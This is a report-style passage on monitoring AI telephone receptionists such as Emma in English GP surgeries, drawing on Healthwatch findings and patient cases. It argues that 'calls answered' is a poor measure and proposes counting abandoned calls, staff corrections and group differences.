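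England's two standards divide the work on a booking line in a similar way, but the method suits a voice assistant less well because Deevy and colleagues assume a machine that gives the same output for the same input. A language model may give different outputs for the same input, and its input depends on what patients say, which depends on what the assistant has just told them. So the supplier can't fully establish how the assistant will behave before the hospital's patients start using it.

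The best reply to the objection is to include claims about whole calls in the safety case and support them with tests of whole calls. One example is the claim that every caller who mentions a symptom reaches a person, which depends on the recogniser, the language model, the telephone system and the receptionist all performing correctly. Such claims still cover only the interactions that someone has imagined. In Ufonia's work, for example, the study of interruptions came a year after MATRIX and its 40 hazardous scenarios. By then, Dora had been ringing patients for several years.

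## AI receptionists in English GP surgeries, and monitoring after release

Tests before release can't find every fault in a voice assistant, so its operator has to keep checking it once patients are using it. Emma, an AI telephone receptionist that the start-up QuantumLoopAI sells to GP surgeries, shows how hard this is. Some surgeries have switched it off and others are glad to have it, but none appears to have published how often it gets requests wrong.

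### What Emma does with a call

The fullest public account of Emma and similar systems is *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), a review by Healthwatch Doncaster, one of the local watchdogs that collect patients' views of health and care in England. The assistant answers at once, however many people are ringing, and asks why the patient is calling. The patient replies in their own words. The assistant then asks some questions, usually including the patient's name, date of birth and address, and sends the surgery a written request. A member of staff reads it and decides what to do, and a GP makes any clinical decision.

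The technology journalist Rory Cellan-Jones describes watching staff handle these requests at the Gordon House surgery in West London in *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*. Emma asked callers the questions from the surgery's online form and recorded their answers. A senior receptionist read the transcript of a call from a man in his late seventies, decided that he needed an appointment fairly soon, and rang him to book one for a couple of days later. Telecompaper's *Wavenet launches new AI Receptionist for GP practices* describes an assistant from another supplier that also leaves its completed questions for staff to review.

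With this design, a misheard date can't change a booking unless a person acts on it. Staff can spot some errors, such as when a patient called Peter appeared in the Gordon House inbox as "Pizza". But staff are unlikely to notice a wrong date of birth or medicine name that looks plausible. The patient has another chance to correct the mistake if staff ring him, but not if they simply pass on a prescription request. An urgent request may also wait unread.

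Accounts differ on whether Emma ranks requests by urgency. Digital Watch's *AI receptionist begins work at UK GP surgery* reports that it prioritises appointments for doctors to review, but Cellan-Jones found that it did no triage at Gordon House. Surgeries may have set it up differently. Each surgery needs to know whether the software changes the order in which staff see requests, because if it does, a misheard symptom could send an urgent request to the bottom of the list.

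### Patients and surgeries that prefer it

Emma answers calls for nearly a million GP patients, according to NDTV's *Meet EMMA*, which takes the figure from the newspaper Metro. The figure isn't an NHS statistic, and it probably covers everyone registered with the surgeries that use Emma, including people who have never rung.

One of those patients is Joan Downing, who is 70 and cares for her brother. She told Metro that she sometimes used to hang up because of the long queue at her Doncaster surgery, and that once, after the surgery started using Emma, she was called back within 15 minutes. Antena 3's *Peste un milion de pacienți ai medicilor de familie din UK*, a Romanian account of the same report, adds that her first call to Emma was about severe swelling in her brother's legs. The surgery sent a paramedic in under an hour, and the swelling turned out to be a side effect of his medication.

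Healthwatch Doncaster heard from many other patients, especially younger ones, who liked that they could state their request without queueing or talking to anyone. A surgery in North Lincolnshire with about 10,500 patients told the BBC that staff contacted most callers within two or three hours, and one of its GPs said that Emma's notes helped him decide what to do. *¿Conseguirá Emma, la recepcionista de inteligencia artificial, conquistar a los pacientes*, Ekko Noticias' Spanish version of the story, also quotes a patient at the surgery who gave up and went there in person because Emma couldn't understand her date of birth.

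### What went wrong for other callers

The most common complaint to Healthwatch Doncaster was that Emma couldn't understand Yorkshire accents. One patient rang four times without being understood and nearly gave up. The manager of another surgery said Emma couldn't take down a patient's postcode. These reports are consistent with measured differences in how well speech recognition handles different accents, although nobody seems to have published a test of Emma on Yorkshire speech.

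Healthwatch Rotherham, the watchdog for a neighbouring area, received similar complaints. Its manager, Kym Gleeson, told the BBC that the system can't always work out what people with broad Yorkshire accents want (Landymore, 2026, *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*). One patient told the watchdog they had hung up and not bothered to book.

Healthwatch Rotherham's monthly bulletins contain further cases. *You said, we did July 2026* (2026) quotes someone whose elderly mother couldn't use her surgery's AI receptionist. In *You said, we did August 2026* (2026), a man reports that his wife, who speaks Urdu, rang her GP but Emma would only speak English, and she couldn't get through to a receptionist. When he tried it himself, Emma acknowledged that she spoke Urdu but continued in English.

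When Emma can't understand a word, it may ask the caller to spell it, and then to spell it again using the phonetic alphabet. This is reasonable because a misheard medicine name could lead to the wrong drug, but most people can't spell their own medicines even in ordinary letters. A patient who wants aciclovir, an antiviral, would have to say "Alfa, Charlie, India, Charlie, Lima, Oscar, Victor, India, Romeo".

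Healthwatch Doncaster points out that this burden falls mostly on people with strong local accents and people whose names are uncommon in English. The recogniser is also most likely to mishear these callers when they spell words aloud, so they do more work and may still fail. A surgery could reduce the burden by having staff ring back about any medicine the assistant can't identify. After an identity check, the assistant could also read out the patient's repeat prescriptions and let her choose.

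One patient who spoke to the watchdog needed to see someone the same day, but the surgery's app had offered her an appointment a week away. She rang instead, in serious pain. The system repeated itself and couldn't understand her, and she ended up in tears. When she explained her symptoms, she was told to go to A&E, and she hung up. Several older patients said they were afraid of saying the wrong thing and being cut off.

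These complaints don't show how often such calls happen, and they can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how many people rang and had no trouble. Healthwatch Doncaster gives its research method as "general feedback", and its report acknowledges that people mostly get in touch when something has gone wrong. However, it heard each complaint from more than one person and about more than one surgery, so these aren't isolated faults.

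### The stroke survivor and the company's reply

Judith Butterfield, 71, was recovering from a stroke that had left her speech fragmented and affected the right side of her body when she tried to book an appointment at her South Yorkshire surgery. Digital Trends, citing her BBC interview, reports that the AI receptionist, Emma, couldn't understand her name and asked her not to use speakerphone. This may be because a speakerphone picks up more echo and background noise, but she needed it because she could use only one hand. After several attempts, she registered with another surgery. Her old surgery has since stopped using Emma.

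QuantumLoopAI replied that Emma is trained on a wide range of accents and dialects, supports 17 languages and lets callers ask for a member of staff at any time, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. The company also said that more than 90% of patients report an improvement. According to the Swedish article *Patienterna lägger på*, from Dagens PS, the company says calls Emma can't understand go to reception.

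These safeguards can fail. Sending calls to reception doesn't help with misunderstandings, because the software doesn't detect them. The caller also has to stay on the line long enough to be transferred. Supporting 17 languages didn't help the Urdu speaker in Rotherham, either because Urdu isn't one of them or because her surgery hadn't switched it on.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret because neither The Next Web nor Dagens PS reports how many patients answered or how the company chose them. For example, if 1,000 patients ring, 100 give up, and the surgery surveys only the 900 who left a request, a 90% result would mean that 810 people, or 81% of callers, reported an improvement. Butterfield might never have received such a survey, since she left the surgery.

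Since 2016, the NHS Accessible Information Standard has required GP surgeries to identify, record, flag and meet patients' communication needs. If a surgery knows that a patient has difficulty speaking after a stroke, it could send her calls straight to staff without her having to ask.

### Settings and staffing

Healthwatch Doncaster concludes that results differ largely because surgeries run these systems differently. One surgery that brought in a system because patients couldn't get through by telephone has put a lot of work into it and is doing well. At a surgery in Barnsley, staff morale collapsed at first and the manager was keen to stop, but after six months she said she would do it again. A surgery in Sheffield switched its system off.

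Another surgery, which had started using Emma because it couldn't recruit or keep receptionists, did the same. Patients who couldn't use Emma began queueing outside before eight in the morning and took the same-day appointments while callers were still answering its questions. Callers accused them of jumping the queue, and both groups took out their anger on the receptionists. The surgery then stopped booking same-day appointments in person, which left people who couldn't manage the telephone with no workable way to get one.

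Surgeries control several settings that affect who gets through, and many didn't know they could change them:

| Setting | What can go wrong | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| List of telephone numbers that always reach a person | Patients don't know about it, or can join only by email or online form | Tell patients and relatives, and let them join by telephone or at the desk |
| How often a caller must ask for a person | She gives up before the transfer | Transfer her the first time she asks |
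| Phrases that trigger a transfer | A patient returning the surgery's call has to answer all the questions | Transfer anyone who says that the surgery asked them to ring |
| Callers with no smartphone or internet | They get a link that they can't open | Transfer them to staff |
| Languages | The right one is switched off, or nobody knows it is available | Switch on the languages patients speak, and tell them |

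Practice managers told the watchdog that the list of numbers was one of their most valuable tools, because the assistant never picks up calls from them. However, calls are matched by phone number, so a patient on the list who rings from her daughter's mobile would presumably still reach the assistant.

A surgery needs someone to read the assistant's output, find the mistakes, ask the supplier for changes and check that they worked. Healthwatch Doncaster considers this a full-time job, and says that the surgeries that did well had assigned someone to it. Surgeries with the fewest staff, which have the strongest reason to buy an AI receptionist, are therefore the least likely to run it well. One manager said that the system itself cost as much as a full-time employee, so a surgery may be paying for the equivalent of two posts.

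This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a handful of surgeries that also differed in their patients and staff. Gordon House is a partial counterexample, because it prepared well and still had problems. Before buying Emma, the surgery spoke to others that had done well with it, set up a trial number and trained its staff. Emma ended the 8 a.m. rush, when 25 people would ring at once. But it didn't ask follow-up questions, so when a patient said "I need medication", staff had to ring back to find out which medication. Callers learned to insist on speaking to a person, the telephone queues returned, and people began turning up at the surgery. Cellan-Jones reports that Gordon House decided to use a break clause in its contract to stop using Emma, though different settings might have made it ask the follow-up questions.

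### Why "calls answered" is a poor measure

Suppliers and surgeries often judge an AI receptionist by the share of calls it answers, but software that can answer every caller at once will score 100% even if it understands none of them. Horton (2025), in *AI, cloud and CMS*, reports that an AI receptionist at 65 dental practices answered more than 50,000 calls "with zero misses". That is a real improvement for anyone who used to get an engaged tone.

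Suppose 300 patients ring a surgery on each of two Mondays. On the second, the assistant has much more trouble understanding them. These figures are made up:

| | First Monday | Second Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who leave a usable request on their first call | 285 | 210 |
| Patients who succeed after ringing again | 10, after two calls each | 50, after three calls each |
| Patients who give up after one call | 5 | 40 |
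| Calls answered | 310 of 310 | 400 of 400 |
| Patients who left no request | 1.7% | 13.3% |

The surgery answered every call on both days, and it answered 90 more on the day the assistant did worse. A patient who has to ring four times adds four answered calls to the total instead of one. A surgery that looked only at answered calls could therefore conclude that the second Monday was busy and successful.

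Some of the 40 patients who gave up will walk in or use the online form, and others may have rung about something trivial. The surgery should worry most about a seriously ill patient who does nothing further, but it can't identify such a patient from the number of calls answered. Healthwatch Doncaster makes this point about the woman who rang in severe pain, whose call would count as answered in the surgery's reports. Patients who move to another surgery are also missing from the complaints figures.

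Some patients also gave up on the old telephone line. Joan Downing used to hang up while queueing. A patient with a speech impediment told STAMMA, a charity for people who stammer, that they heard laughter on the line when trying to book, hung up, and waited two weeks before going to a walk-in clinic. To compare an assistant fairly with the old line, a surgery should count hang-ups, repeated calls and walk-ins for a few weeks before installing it, and again afterwards.

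### What to count instead

Each kind of failure that patients and surgeries have reported leaves a trace somewhere, but usually not in the same place:

| What to count | How to find it | A case it could have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that end before the patient has left a request or reached a person | Call records, with staff ringing back a sample | The patient who hung up and didn't book |
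| Repeated calls from one number within two days | Call records | The patient who rang four times |
| People who walk in because the telephone failed | One question at the desk | The patient whose date of birth Emma couldn't understand |
| Requests for a person, and how many succeed | Call records and sampled audio | The Urdu speaker who never reached a receptionist |
| Corrections by staff | A button beside each request for "wrong" or "incomplete" | "Pizza" for Peter, and requests with no medicine named |
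| Time until staff read each request | Times in the inbox | An urgent message that waits too long |
| Differences between the audio and the written request | Reviewers who listen to a random sample | A plausible but wrong medicine name |

Staff corrections are cheap to collect, but they include only the errors that staff notice. Sampled audio can show how many they miss. Suppose a surgery receives 3,000 requests in a month and staff correct 90 of them. Reviewers listen to 400 randomly chosen calls, compare each with the written request, and find errors in 20. Staff had corrected 12 of those 20, or 60%. The total number of requests with errors is then about

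90 ÷ 0.6 = 150

so about 60 went uncorrected. With only 20 errors in the sample, the true total could easily be anywhere from about 115 to 230. The surgery also needs to know what the uncorrected errors were, since 60 misspelt street names matter less than one wrong drug.

Listening to the sample would take the reviewers more than 13 hours at two minutes a call. A smaller surgery could listen to fewer random calls and add some that are more likely to contain serious errors, such as requests for medicines and calls in which the assistant asked the caller to spell something. It should estimate the overall error rate from the random calls alone, because including the riskier calls would make the rate look too high.

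The surgery should also break down its results by group. Suppose 2,000 patients ring in a month, and 100 of them have a communication need on their record:

| Patients | Number who ring | Give up | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded communication need | 1,900 | 76 | 4% |
| Recorded communication need | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 2,000 | 106 | 5.3% |

Nearly a third of the smaller group can't get through, which isn't apparent from the overall rate of 5.3%. The Accessible Information Standard requires surgeries to record these needs, so many should already have the data for this comparison. They can also compare patients by age and by whether they need an interpreter. Medical records don't list accents, so reviewers would have to note repeated questions and requests for spelling as they listened, and compare how often different speakers faced them.

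Callers who give up early may never reach the identity check. The surgery can match many of their telephone numbers to patient records, but not withheld numbers or borrowed telephones. It also has to report separately on patients who are listed to always reach a person. If it moved the 100 patients in the second row onto that list, the assistant's overall rate would fall to 4%, even though the assistant would understand no one better. Those patients would be better off, but someone would still have to check that reception answered their calls.

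Staff should investigate each serious incident individually, even when average performance is good. Serious incidents include a prescription for the wrong drug, a request filed under another patient's name, and a delay to urgent care. Staff should listen to the recording, work out which stage failed and look for similar calls. They can then add the cause to the hazard log and test the next version with the same error. They should also investigate near misses, such as a wrong drug that a pharmacist notices, because the same mistake may be missed next time.

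### NHS guidance and shared data

NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) leaves the decision to buy with each surgery but tells it to carry out clinical safety assurance first, including checking the product against DCB0129, the standard for manufacturers. Surgeries should also plan for the system failing and keep other routes open for people who may struggle with it, such as those with disabilities or language barriers. The guidance suggests asking for a service available 99.9% of the time during core hours. This target covers breakdowns but not failures to understand callers.

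The guidance also warns of a gap in monitoring. Surgeries must supply eight measures about their telephone calls to a national collection, usually through their telephone company. If calls go first to an AI receptionist from a different supplier, the surgery and the telephone company may no longer know the total number of calls. The information a surgery needs may then be in several places: the AI supplier has the audio and the abandoned calls, the telephone company has the transferred calls, and only the front desk knows who walked in. A surgery's contract should therefore give it access to the recordings and call records.

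More general guidance is also available. NHS England (2025) reports that its South East primary care team has published a guide to managing software risks in GP practices. Healthwatch Doncaster has written its own guide, in which it asks surgeries to consult patients before buying a system and to count the people who gave up. It says almost nobody currently counts them. The local NHS planning body can't order a surgery to follow that guide, or to switch an assistant on or off.

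No NHS body appears to have published an evaluation of Emma or a count of incidents involving AI receptionists. Surgeries would benefit from shared figures, because a single surgery handles too few calls for its staff to notice rare errors. If one request in 10,000 ends with the wrong drug, a surgery with 3,000 requests a month would have such a case about once every three months, and staff might treat each as a one-off. A hundred surgeries of that size would have about 30 cases a month, enough to show a pattern. Even informal comparison is difficult. The manager in Barnsley told Healthwatch Doncaster that she would have liked to talk to surgeries already using such a system before she started, but there was nowhere to do it.
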